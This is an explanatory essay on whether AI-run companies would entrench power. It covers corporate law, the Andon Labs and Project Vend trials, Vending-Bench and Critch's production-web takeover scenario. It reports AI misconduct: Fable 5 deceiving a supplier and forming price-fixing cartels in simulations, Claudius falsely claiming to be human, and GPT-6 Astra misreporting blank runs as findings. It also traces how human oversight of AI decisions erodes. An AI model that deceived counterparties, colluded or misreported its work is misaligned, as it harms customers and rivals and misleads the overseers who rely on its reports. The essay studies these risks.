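# Companies run by AI without human judgement: would they entrench existing power?

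## What would it mean to take humans out of a company, and what is the fear?

In an automated company, AI makes the ongoing decisions without a human approving each one. The company may still have human owners and a human board. Some writers on AI risk expect competition to make such companies common. They fear that these companies would pursue profit with less restraint than people do, and that law, money and society's dependence on them would then protect them from the people they harm. Others expect the companies only to make their shareholders richer, or expect voters and courts to restrain them. Much of the dispute is about what people do inside companies today.

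### The parts of a company

A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. The accountants' body ICAEW says a company "can operate only through living individuals", such as its directors or their delegates, but with automation that may no longer be true.

A company is legally separate from its owners, so its debts are not theirs. Under limited liability, owners are responsible for business debts only up to the value of their investment, as the UK government's guide *Set up a private limited company* explains. If a bakery chain fails owing $5 million, a shareholder who put in $10,000 loses that money but owes the creditors nothing more. In *Foundations of Corporate Law*, Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017) find that business companies practically everywhere share five features: legal personality, limited liability, shares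 that owners can sell, management under a board, and ownership by investors.

Shareholders own the company but mostly do not run it. Many large American companies register in Delaware, and under that state's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the business or directs those who do. Every director must be a natural person (a human being), and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove any of them. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language account of its law, lists setting long-term strategy and hiring and firing the top executives among the board's tasks. Some major deals also need the shareholders' consent. Directors may not have the company break the law to make money, and they must make a good-faith effort to see that it obeys environmental, labour and criminal law.

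Below the board, managers turn strategy into budgets and prices, and staff carry out the work. According to the UK government's *Running a limited company*, British directors can hire others for the day-to-day work, but they stay legally responsible for the company's records, accounts and performance, and the penalties for failing in their duties include prosecution.

People at all these levels use judgement, but in very different amounts. Shareholders use it when they vote each year or sell their shares. Directors use it at meetings, relying largely on papers that managers wrote. Managers use it all day. A driver who refuses to take out a van with bad brakes is also using judgement, though nobody would record that as a company decision.

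People in these positions also have their own interests, which creates the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when you cannot see everything they do. Armour and colleagues trace most of company law to three versions of this problem: conflicts between managers and shareholders, between controlling shareholders and other shareholders, and between shareholders and the company's creditors and employees. None of the three covers someone who lives next to the company's factory and has no contract with the company. That person depends on other branches of law and on whether anyone inside the company takes notice.

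### Three degrees of automation

Suppose a bakery chain sells 100,000 loaves a week at $4.00 each. The price of flour has risen, and each loaf now costs $3.20 to make and sell, so the chain makes a profit of $80,000 a week. Should it raise its price to $4.40?

Suppose first that AI only advises. A pricing program forecasts that the rise would lose 3% of sales and lift weekly profit to $116,400 (97,000 loaves at a margin of $1.20). A manager reads the forecast and decides. She may take the full rise, or she may settle on $4.20 because several of the shops serve a town where the mill has just closed and she remembers the complaints last time. The forecast accounts for complaints only through their effect on sales.

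Now suppose that AI decides and a human approves. The program sets a price of $4.40, and the manager must approve it before it takes effect, which makes her a "human in the loop". She can still refuse, but she has little time to consider each price. If the chain sells 300 products in 40 shops and the program revises every price weekly, she has 12,000 approvals to give, and a forty-hour week leaves her 12 seconds for each. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same problem in a scenario called the production web, where an automated system places hundreds of orders while the human managers are still reviewing the first batch. The scenario is fictional, but the shortage of time would be hard to avoid in a real company. The obvious remedy is to send the manager only the unusual changes, but then the program decides all the others alone.

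When AI decides alone, it changes the price overnight, and any remaining manager reads about it in a monthly report. People can still set limits beforehand, such as capping any single rise at 5%, and they can change the program or switch it off afterwards. But no person reviews this particular rise before customers pay it. In an automated company, AI makes most decisions this way, including whom to hire, what to borrow and which suppliers to drop. Many firms will use all three degrees at once, with software setting prices, a human approving loans and the board taking advice from AI on a merger.

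None of this requires anyone to leave the board. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues, using tax work as an example, that once an independent tool outperforms the human specialists who might check it, directors could probably fulfil their duties without paying for the check. The need for board oversight would then shrink task by task, since machines may also become better at monitoring. *The Delaware Way* is in slight tension with this, because it expects directors to review critically what management gives them. However, Delaware courts typically step in only for gross negligence, meaning a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. A board that trusted a system with a better record than any accountant would have a good defence. So a company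 could plausibly have a full set of human directors, all acting lawfully, and almost no human judgement in what it does from month to month.

### The argument

The fear about such companies is a special case of a broader thesis. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly aligned with human interests. This alignment is partly explicit, because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly implicit, because none of these systems could function without human participation.

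The bakery chain faces explicit controls, since customers who dislike the $4.40 loaf can shop elsewhere and shareholders who dislike the board can replace it. The chain also needs a town with wages to spend and bakers who turn up at four in the morning. The bakers will leave if it treats them badly enough. These needs restrain the chain too, although nobody designed them as safeguards, and both weaken if baking, deliveries and accounts are automated across the whole economy. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments, arguing that a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits, rather than its citizens' labour, has little incentive to keep representing those citizens.

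Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces the people these systems relied on. It can happen without AI systems plotting against anyone. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, stresses that the AI systems follow directions and that the first firms to adopt them succeed. The problem appears later, when a board tries to change course against its AI's advice and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. 80,000 Hours says the likelihood of any of this is very uncertain. The thesis rests on reasoning about incentives, since no economy has yet gone through the change it describes.

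How bad the loss would be depends on whether it is relative or absolute. Relative disempowerment means that humans hold a shrinking share of wealth and influence compared with AI systems, even if they grow richer. Absolute disempowerment means that people can do and obtain less than before, until at the extreme they cannot meet basic needs. European aristocrats went through something like relative disempowerment during industrialisation. Their class lost much of its command over society, yet many of its members lived no worse, and most other people came to live better. Optimists about AI find that precedent reassuring, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that human flourishing takes substantial resources. A system that did not need people might use those resources for something else, which would turn a relative loss into an absolute one.

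Applied to companies, the thesis becomes an argument in five steps.

1. Competition removes people from decisions, because a firm that waits for human approval loses business to one that does not.
2. AI then pursues profit without the restraint those people supplied. The manager who would have settled for $4.20 has gone, and nothing stands in for her reluctance.
3. Law, money and dependence protect the resulting companies. They hold property in their own names, and governments come to need their taxes.
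4. Resistance fails, and so do the institutions meant to help. Workers have little labour left to withdraw, and regulators and courts cannot keep up.
5. The result is entrenchment, a state in which those who hold wealth or control become much harder to displace than before.

Each step can fail separately. The bakery might keep its manager because having a person approve the few decisions that matter costs very little. People inside companies may never have restrained the pursuit of profit very much, so removing them would change less than feared. A legislature could deny limited liability to a company that no human runs, and voters could insist on it. Even if every step but the last held, automated companies might ruin one another every few years and leave nobody entrenched.

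Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an 80% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so the whole sequence is less likely than not even though each step is likely. This calculation is limited because steps can hold in part, and entrenchment could happen without all five, for instance if owners who kept humans involved in every decision used their profits to buy political favour.

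The fourth step has drawn the most direct criticism. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues together with a related one, and objects that both count only the feedback that reinforces a risk and leave out the feedback that would check it. In both, he argues, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas past technologies met conflict and organised interests that changed their course. The objection is fair about emphasis but overstates the omission, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer that companies would spend their growing economic power on influencing policy and public opinion, and so weaken the opposition in advance. Jedlička offers historical analogies to illustrate how paths can branch. These show that resistance is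 likely to matter, but not whether it would win.

A more practical reply comes from *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a proposal for "A-corps", companies with human owners through which AI agents would act. (An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts and messages.) The paper argues that the charge that A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment has to be weighed against the alternatives, since the returns from automating labour will go somewhere in any case. It also argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. These powers are the explicit half of the alignment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and they would answer that votes have carried weight partly because states needed the voters' work. Whether votes would still carry weight once states no longer need that work is probably the deepest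 disagreement in the debate.

### Owners locked in, or owners displaced

Entrenchment could favor different groups. In one outcome, today's owners become harder to dislodge. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that, by default, automation sends less money to workers and more to the owners of capital, and lets small groups do what once took many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Leaders have had to persuade workforces like these that the undertaking was at least acceptable, but an owner with an AI workforce wouldn't need to. In this outcome, the bakery chain's shareholders are firmly in charge and everyone else loses out.

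In the other outcome, the owners lose control too. They still hold their shares and may still collect dividends, but they can no longer steer the company. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of informal research notes, sorts the possibilities along two scales, one from human to AI power and the other from deliberate power-seeking to unplanned drift. The notes also point out that a loss of human control need not concentrate power, which could instead spread across many non-human actors. For example, ten thousand automated companies might compete fiercely enough to raise no antitrust concerns and still be outside human control.

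Evidence for one of these outcomes can count against the other. If shareholders can quickly replace an AI manager while profits continue, that strengthens the case that owners will entrench their power and weakens the case that they will lose control. If AI managers conceal losses or spend money on projects no owner wanted, the reverse is true, and today's rich look less secure. The two findings partly cancel, so they can't simply be added together as evidence of "entrenched power". The outcomes could also happen in sequence, with owners gaining power over workers and voters for some years before losing control themselves. So if shareholders are content early on, either outcome is still possible.

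Ignorance alone doesn't displace an owner either. Most people who hold shares through a pension fund have no idea what the companies did last week, and the companies still pay them. But this arrangement works because directors, analysts and journalists do know, and automation would remove some of them. The 80,000 Hours example of the plummeting share price is similarly ambiguous. A board that follows its AI because the AI makes more money has lost nothing as long as its shareholders want money. Whether the shareholders still have control becomes clear when they want something else, such as cheaper bread in the town where the mill closed. If the chain can give up some profit to do this and survive, its owners still control it. If rivals would then drive it out of business, the owners have lost that choice to competition, as also happens to owners of companies staffed by people.

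## What happens when AI is given a business to run?

In the trials of 2025 and 2026, AI could do only parts of the job of running a business. Agents hired staff, chose stock, set prices and bargained with suppliers. They also lost money running a shop in a good location and let customers talk them into giving goods away. In simulations, some lied to suppliers and formed cartels. People still signed the leases, reviewed the serious decisions and did the physical work.

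### Andon Market

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses, opened a shop in the city in April 2026. The founders signed a three-year lease and put Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models, in charge. They gave it $100,000, a company credit card and the goal of turning a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, but the founders thought that unlikely.

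Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also chooses the products and sets the prices. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes shelves stocked with candles, tote bags, coffee-table games and books about AI. Luna also mishandled the staff schedules. The human attendants greet customers, restock the shelves and make the place "feel, well, human", in the words of Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

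By September, the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. Revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. The reporter wanted a can of soda. The clerk at the counter could have sold it in seconds, but the reporter had to order it from Luna by telephone. Luna misheard the brand, Olipop, and replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

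The shop spent $40,000 in five months, and at that rate the money would run out around the end of April 2027, with about two years left on the lease. This may make its finances look worse than they are, because some of the money probably went on stock that is still on the shelves, and a human shopkeeper might also have lost money in the first five months. On the other hand, few new boutiques get free publicity from Bloomberg and Axios. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. If that is right, the owners may not mind the losses much, and they have a reason to make Luna sound more independent than it is.

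Accounts of its independence differ. Fortune (2026) describes Andon's businesses as having no human decision-makers. A lead agent acts as chief executive, and sub-agents handle purchasing, logistics and customer messages. But the SFGate reporter wrote that people still rubber-stamp any decision Luna makes. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* (also quoted by Slashdot) that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back, to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended. Luna has also repeatedly asked him to pick up an electrical cover that it misidentifies as a loose coaster.

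These accounts are consistent if people approve stock orders as a formality but carefully check decisions that could end in court. The candle order suggests this, since anyone who looked at it closely would probably have cut it. The shop's first dismissal, in August 2026, of an employee who had been late to 17 of 23 shifts, also suggests this. Although headlines described it as an AI firing someone, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna issued repeated warnings and then recommended dismissal, and that people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

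Luna was also slow to act. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna forgot a policy it had written and someone had to remind it. The clerk who ignores some of its requests still calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility when staff need time off. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* also describes a shop with losses and contented employees. Some of this mild treatment comes from protections that people at Andon Labs built in for the workers, and some seems to come from Luna's poor memory. The difference matters for predicting how later systems will behave, because a Luna that remembered its own rules would probably have acted well before the seventeenth late shift.

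A sister trial in Stockholm started better. Andon Labs signed the lease on a café and gave an agent named Mona a budget and full authority over operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered only the café's first weeks. That is too short a period to tell whether the café did well because Mona managed it well or because customers were curious about an AI manager.

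### Project Vend

Andon Labs had started smaller, with a vending business in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the business for about a month under the name Claudius. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers on the office messaging system. According to the part of its instructions that Willison reproduces in *Project Vend*, Claudius's task was to "generate profits", and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

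Claudius lost money anyway. The order to make a profit did not make this model ruthless or even firm, and Anthropic's employees goaded it into selling them tungsten cubes (small, heavy and expensive blocks of metal) at a substantial loss. At one point it also falsely told customers that it was a human wearing a blue blazer. It had nothing to gain from this claim, so it was more likely confused than dishonest.

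Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers a longer phase with Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Anthropic added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and gave Claudius software for keeping customer records. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and Anthropic attributes at least some of the improvement to changes in the setup. The Decoder reports that Claudius remained open to manipulation and still made legal errors, and that agents without strict guidelines were often too friendly to do business well. Around the same time, *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded another such machine to give away its entire stock.

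Making a profit from an office vending machine is relatively easy, because customers are close by and there are few rivals. But these customers were unusually keen to trick the shopkeeper, which made it harder. The results are also out of date, since Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old and several stronger models have followed it. The finding about the setup may stay relevant for longer. Companies staffed by people also depend on records and rules to catch individual mistakes, and an automated company could use them without waiting for a better model.

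### Vending-Bench and the cartels

Real shops produce evidence slowly, so Andon Labs also built a simulation. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending machine business for one simulated year. It manages stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model's main score is its average over five runs. Averaging reduces the effect of luck, but it can hide a run that went badly wrong, which matters because the owner of a real company gets only one run.

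Vending-Bench measures whether an agent can stay coherent and make money for a whole year, so a lie that lowers a supplier's price helps the agent as long as nobody in the simulation punishes it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of today's Fable 5.2, told a supplier, as a negotiating tactic, that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, which it described as "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

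Andon Labs then had Fable 5 compete directly against Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT 5.5, and only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. A cartel is a group of rivals who agree not to undercut one another. Suppose two bakeries each sell a loaf for $4.00, and each loaf costs $3.20 to make. Either could win customers by charging $3.80, but if they agree to charge $4.40, both can earn more at their customers' expense. Competition law generally forbids such agreements. Simpler pricing programs have learned to keep prices high in economists' experiments, but Fable 5 went further by suggesting the arrangement to its competitors.

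These tests were simulations, and a model that suspects this may treat a lie as a move in a game. The results still suggest that knowing the law isn't enough to keep an AI manager within it. They also suggest that a better AI manager isn't necessarily more ruthless. Opus 4.8 largely dropped the deceptive tactics of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but Fable 5 then returned to them. The conduct of these models seems to depend heavily on how the developer trained them. A company that replaces its AI manager with the next version could therefore get one that behaves differently, without having asked for the change.

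The real shops and the simulations seem to contradict each other, since Claudius gave in easily and Fable 5 organised cartels. Part of the reason is that Fable 5 is a much newer and more capable model. The two may also have behaved differently because of whom they dealt with. Claudius gave way to people who were chatting with it, and developers train chat models to be helpful to the person in the conversation. Fable 5 was hard on suppliers and rivals, whom it had no reason to please. If that explanation is right, an automated company might be charming to its customers while cheating everyone else it deals with. The effect of the emphasis on profit is harder to judge, because the trials differed in so many other ways. A clean test would give one model the same business twice, once with an order to maximise profit and once without.

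### Buying a company for an AI to run

In July 2026, the startup Skyfall AI announced a more ambitious trial. It planned to buy a small software or e-commerce company for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it, according to Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*. The founders had first tried their system on *RollerCoaster Tycoon*, a theme park management game. People would keep only the legal and regulatory duties, which PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* lists as signing the purchase documents, setting up banking and filing taxes. Skyfall aimed to double the company's revenue within six months and promised to publish the results, including any failures.

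Even a company that Skyfall bought on the day of its July announcement would have until January 2027 to meet the six-month deadline, which has not passed yet. So far the plan is evidence of what founders are willing to try. Doubling revenue is also a weak test, and profit would be harder to fake. A company can double its revenue by selling goods below cost, the way Claudius sold tungsten cubes.

The limits of the technology are clearer in Skyfall's plan for the staff. BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* reports that Skyfall wanted its first company to have either an owner-operator or one to five workers, whom it would send off with a "generous departure package". Co-founder Sam Pasupalak acknowledged that AI cannot replicate the management of human relationships. Buying such a small company would leave almost no relationships to manage, at least among its own staff. Pasupalak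 expects to offer similar packages at the larger companies Skyfall plans to buy later, where customers and suppliers may have dealt with the same people for years.

A newer model has had a shorter trial at starting a business. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 for a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues and began setting up scheduled tasks. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. Fable estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%.

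He stopped it before launch because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them nothing good in return. He thought a few hours of human work a week could have filled the gaps, which is far more than 20 minutes a month but far less than a full-time job. If he is right, one person could look after several such businesses at once.

More evidence may come soon, because Andon Labs announced in September 2026 that it would let others use Pion, the platform it uses for its own businesses, starting with a waiting list. Pion gives agents email, telephone, banking and a web browser. The table below shows what people contributed to the main trials so far.

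| Trial | AI model | Length | Money | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Market | Claude models | Since April 2026 | $100,000 down to $60,000 by September | Signed the lease, supplied the money, reviewed decisions, carried out the dismissal, staffed the shop |
| Project Vend, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About a month in 2025 | Lost money | Set up the machine and its software |
| Project Vend, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Reported in December 2025 | Few loss-making weeks by the end | Opened new sites, added tools, reworked the setup |
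| Vending-Bench 2 | Many models | One simulated year, five runs each | Simulated | Built the simulation, then left the agent to run the business |
| Skyfall AI (plan) | Skyfall's own system | Six-month target | Aims to double revenue | Would sign the purchase, set up banking and file taxes |

### Office work

Running a shop tests many skills at once, so it is hard to tell which of them caused the agent to fail. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on separate pieces of its own staff's work and judged them as it would judge an employee. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would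 still have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had handed it in.

Some of the failures would be dangerous in a manager. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these blanks as a key finding about the models it was testing. A shop manager who made the same mistake would conclude that customers had stopped wanting bread when a broken till had failed to record sales. In general, the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement.

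Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task, though Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in a month while OpenAI's did not change. Two Claude models also matched a contractor at analysing a data center. However, the models preferred their own output to better work by people. An AI manager with that bias would turn down good advice from its remaining staff, and an AI auditor with it might approve bad work that resembles its own.

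These averages don't measure how close a job is to disappearing, because the last few requirements may be the hardest. But once a model meets them all, the work can change quickly. Epoch dropped the task of making basic charts from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

AI is further from doing tax work without human checks. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* used tax as an example of work that directors might one day stop paying people to check, but Skyfall left the tax returns to people. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives agents 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files of client records in total, and an attempt passes if it meets 95% of the requirements. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of the time. That standard is high, but tax authorities also set a high standard, and for now a board that dropped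 the human check would be taking a serious risk.

By contrast, Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it may be too high if those models share the bias that Epoch found.

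Other evidence from inside Anthropic is less dramatic but supports the same conclusion. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult moments in real research. Claude did at least as well 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast. METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, concluded in November that the company's August report had understated the acceleration.

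Claude can lead a quarter of the work at a leading AI laboratory and still struggle to sell soda, partly because AI research gives faster feedback than running a shop. Much of that research is programming, where an agent can run its code and find out within minutes whether it works. Luna may need months to learn that its candles don't sell, and by then it may have forgotten why it ordered them. Anthropic also has engineers on hand to correct Claude, so the 26% figure measures how much AI can lead with expert supervision, not how much it could do without it.

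### What AI can do alone

AI can now do much of a small company's routine office work with nobody checking each step. It can advertise a job, interview the applicants, write to suppliers, order stock, change prices and make simple charts. It will make mistakes, such as ordering too many candles, but a small shop can survive mistakes like that. AI is further along in programming. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, although engineers still direct and review it.

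I would not extend that to whole departments, let alone whole companies.

Nobody has yet shown that an agent can do a company's taxes reliably, pick products that people want to buy, or notice when its own results make no sense. The evidence on managing people is mixed. Luna's staff seem to like it, but it needed a reminder to enforce its own rules, and one clerk decides for himself which of its instructions to follow.

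Some of the jobs that people kept in these trials will probably last longer than others. People sign leases and open bank accounts largely because the law and the banks require a person to be accountable. An agent could probably fill in the forms today, so a change in the law, such as the 2026 proposal to let AI manage companies in Delaware, might remove some of those jobs quickly. Restocking shelves is physical work, which Luna hired people to do. Correcting the AI's mistakes should take less time as models improve.

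Whether a person has to approve an AI's decisions depends more on the owners than on the technology. Andon Labs could stop reviewing Luna's dismissals tomorrow, and the shop would open as usual. The review costs the company little, because it runs one small shop as an experiment and can afford to lose money there. A chain with thin margins and faster rivals would have more reason to drop the review.

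## Why would competition remove people from company decisions?

A bakery chain that stops having people approve its AI's decisions saves their wages and can act sooner. If its rivals must then copy it to survive, people lose their role in company decisions even though nobody set out to remove them. Writers on AI described this process years before any AI could run even a small shop.

### The ascended economy

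In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in technology, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved also wants something else.

Alexander then replaced these people one at a time. Software designs the batteries, robots build them, an algorithm runs the firm and an automated investment fund owns it. Finally, even the customers are replaced, because the batteries power trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. Each decision to replace the inventor, the workers or the chief executive is a good one if judged by profit. If every company did the same, they would create what Alexander called an ascended economy, in which companies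 trade with one another and growth no longer benefits anyone.

Alexander acknowledged the objection that companies exist because somebody pays them, and that the money should lead back to a human customer or investor. Two companies could keep each other in business without a human buyer if one traded mining robots for the other's steel, but nobody has a reason to set up such a pair on purpose. Gradual drift away from what humans want seems more likely. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and the final customer, and each preserves 99% of what the next one wants, only about 37% is left by the hundredth. Alexander still expected humans to remain the "stockholders of last resort", and he doubted that the future would look like this at all, because he thought superintelligent AI would probably arrive too suddenly for a whole economy to form around it.

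### The production web

Competition is central to the production web, the scenario in which machines place orders faster than managers can review them. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

In the first version, 1a, software firms sell a "management assistant" that analyses a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff and even settle some disputes. Companies that make little use of it fall behind, so the rest adopt it too, and some replace their chief executives. The most automated companies close deals fastest and increasingly deal with each other. Builders, utilities, materials suppliers and robotic factories eventually form a self-sufficient network. One of these companies develops an AI engineer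 that can improve the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced the workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

In this scenario, people can buy plentiful goods at very low prices. But the companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and auditors lose track of their payments. The boards can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. Antitrust lawsuits fail because they require proof of harm to consumers, who are getting bargains. By the time people agree that the companies' aims threaten human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut down the well-defended factories. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

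Critch told the story twice more with some of the roles changed.

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI takes over first | Management | Engineering | Management |
| Banks | Companies abandon them for digital currencies | As in 1a | Some automate themselves and keep the companies' business |
| Governments | Lose the paper trail | As in 1a | Demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract companies, and the others follow or fall behind |
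| Ending | Humans die out | Humans die out | Humans die out |

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. "Robust" means that it continues when someone disturbs one participant, and "agent-agnostic" means that it doesn't matter who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and different people can lead at different times. In the production web, competition keeps automation going in a similar way, because any company that automates slowly loses business, whichever department it was slow to automate.

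Changing one participant's mind does little to stop such a process. A bakery chain that kept all its managers on principle would lose customers to a cheaper chain, and the town would end up with automated bakeries anyway. Critch points out that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than just one member. For companies, that means easing the pressure on all of them at once. If the law required every chain to have a person approve its price rises, none would lose business by doing so.

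Critch wrote all three versions to end the same way, so they can't confirm the claim, but they do show why blocking one path to that ending might not be enough. A ban on digital currencies, for example, would disrupt 1a but not 1c. The claim is more convincing about the early steps than the late ones. Companies will adopt software that makes them more money, and it hardly matters whether it replaces managers or engineers first. The final catastrophe also requires governments everywhere to fail and AI to pursue aims its owners don't share, which is why Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, objects that competition alone would not cause it. Even the early steps may vary by industry. Critch cites research which found that companies have sometimes competed to raise safety standards.

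In a later piece of fiction, *Looking back from 2041*, the change begins more slowly. The first corporations without human workers appear in 2032 as gimmicks with human boards, and they do rather badly. Many companies then automate all their management, while people keep doing the physical work until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s. Andon Market already divides work between AI and people in roughly this way.

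### Four incentives, and staff that can be copied

Kulveit and colleagues name four incentives that would lead companies to hand decisions to AI. The first is competitive pressure, as in Critch's story, which applies once AI chooses suppliers and investments better or faster than people do. The second is scalability. A good human buyer takes years to train, but a chain with one good AI buyer can run a thousand copies for the cost of the computing. The third is gaps in regulation. Employers of people must deal with minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, while few such costs apply to AI. The fourth is that companies and workers invest less in skills they expect AI to replace.

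Companies could start investing less in their employees' skills before AI is good enough to justify it. A retail chain that expects AI to do its buying in five years has little reason to train a buyer now. By then, it may have nobody who can tell whether the AI buys well, and it may hand over the job because it has no alternative.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) took the argument about scalability furthest in *What fully automated firms will look like*. He argues that a firm staffed by human-level AI could copy its best worker or team as often as it could pay for the computing. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central version would absorb what all the copies learned, including details of customer conversations and engineering decisions that reach the real Pichai only as summaries. A successful firm could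 also clone itself to enter another industry. Human firms can't do this, because much of what makes them good is in their employees' heads.

If such a firm kept a human in the loop, thousands of AI copies would have to wait for someone who can't absorb what they know and can't be copied. That would cost the firm far more than the person's salary. Patel was only 25% sure that his picture was roughly right, and he expected even these firms to need the market to correct them, since a company that relies on its own internal planning can lose touch with its customers. Copying also multiplies mistakes, because forty copies of Luna might all order too many candles, whereas forty human shop managers would misjudge demand in different ways and some of their errors would cancel out.

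### When is a reviewer worth paying for?

All these incentives push companies the same way, but a simple calculation suggests that they will stop at different points. Suppose a reviewer costs the company w dollars a day and checks r decisions a day, so that each review costs w/r. Suppose also that the AI gets a decision wrong with probability p, that a wrong decision costs the company L dollars, and that the reviewer catches every mistake. A review then saves pL on average. A company that cares only about profit keeps the reviewer only if

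pL > w/r

A reviewer who is paid $400 a day and checks 50 decisions a day costs $8 per decision. If the AI errs once in a thousand decisions, the reviewer is worth keeping only when an error costs the company more than $8,000. At $5,000 per error, each review saves $5 on average, so the company drops the reviewer. At $10,000, each review saves $10 on average, so the company keeps the reviewer. The table shows how easily other changes can reverse the decision to keep the reviewer.

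| Situation | Cost per review | Saving per review | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error costs $5,000 | $8 | $5 | Drop |
| An error costs $10,000 | $8 | $10 | Keep |
| An error costs $10,000, but the AI errs half as often | $8 | $5 | Drop |
| An error costs $10,000, but the reviewer misses half the errors | $8 | $5 | Drop |
| An error costs $10,000, but waiting for approval loses $3 of business | $11 | $10 | Drop |

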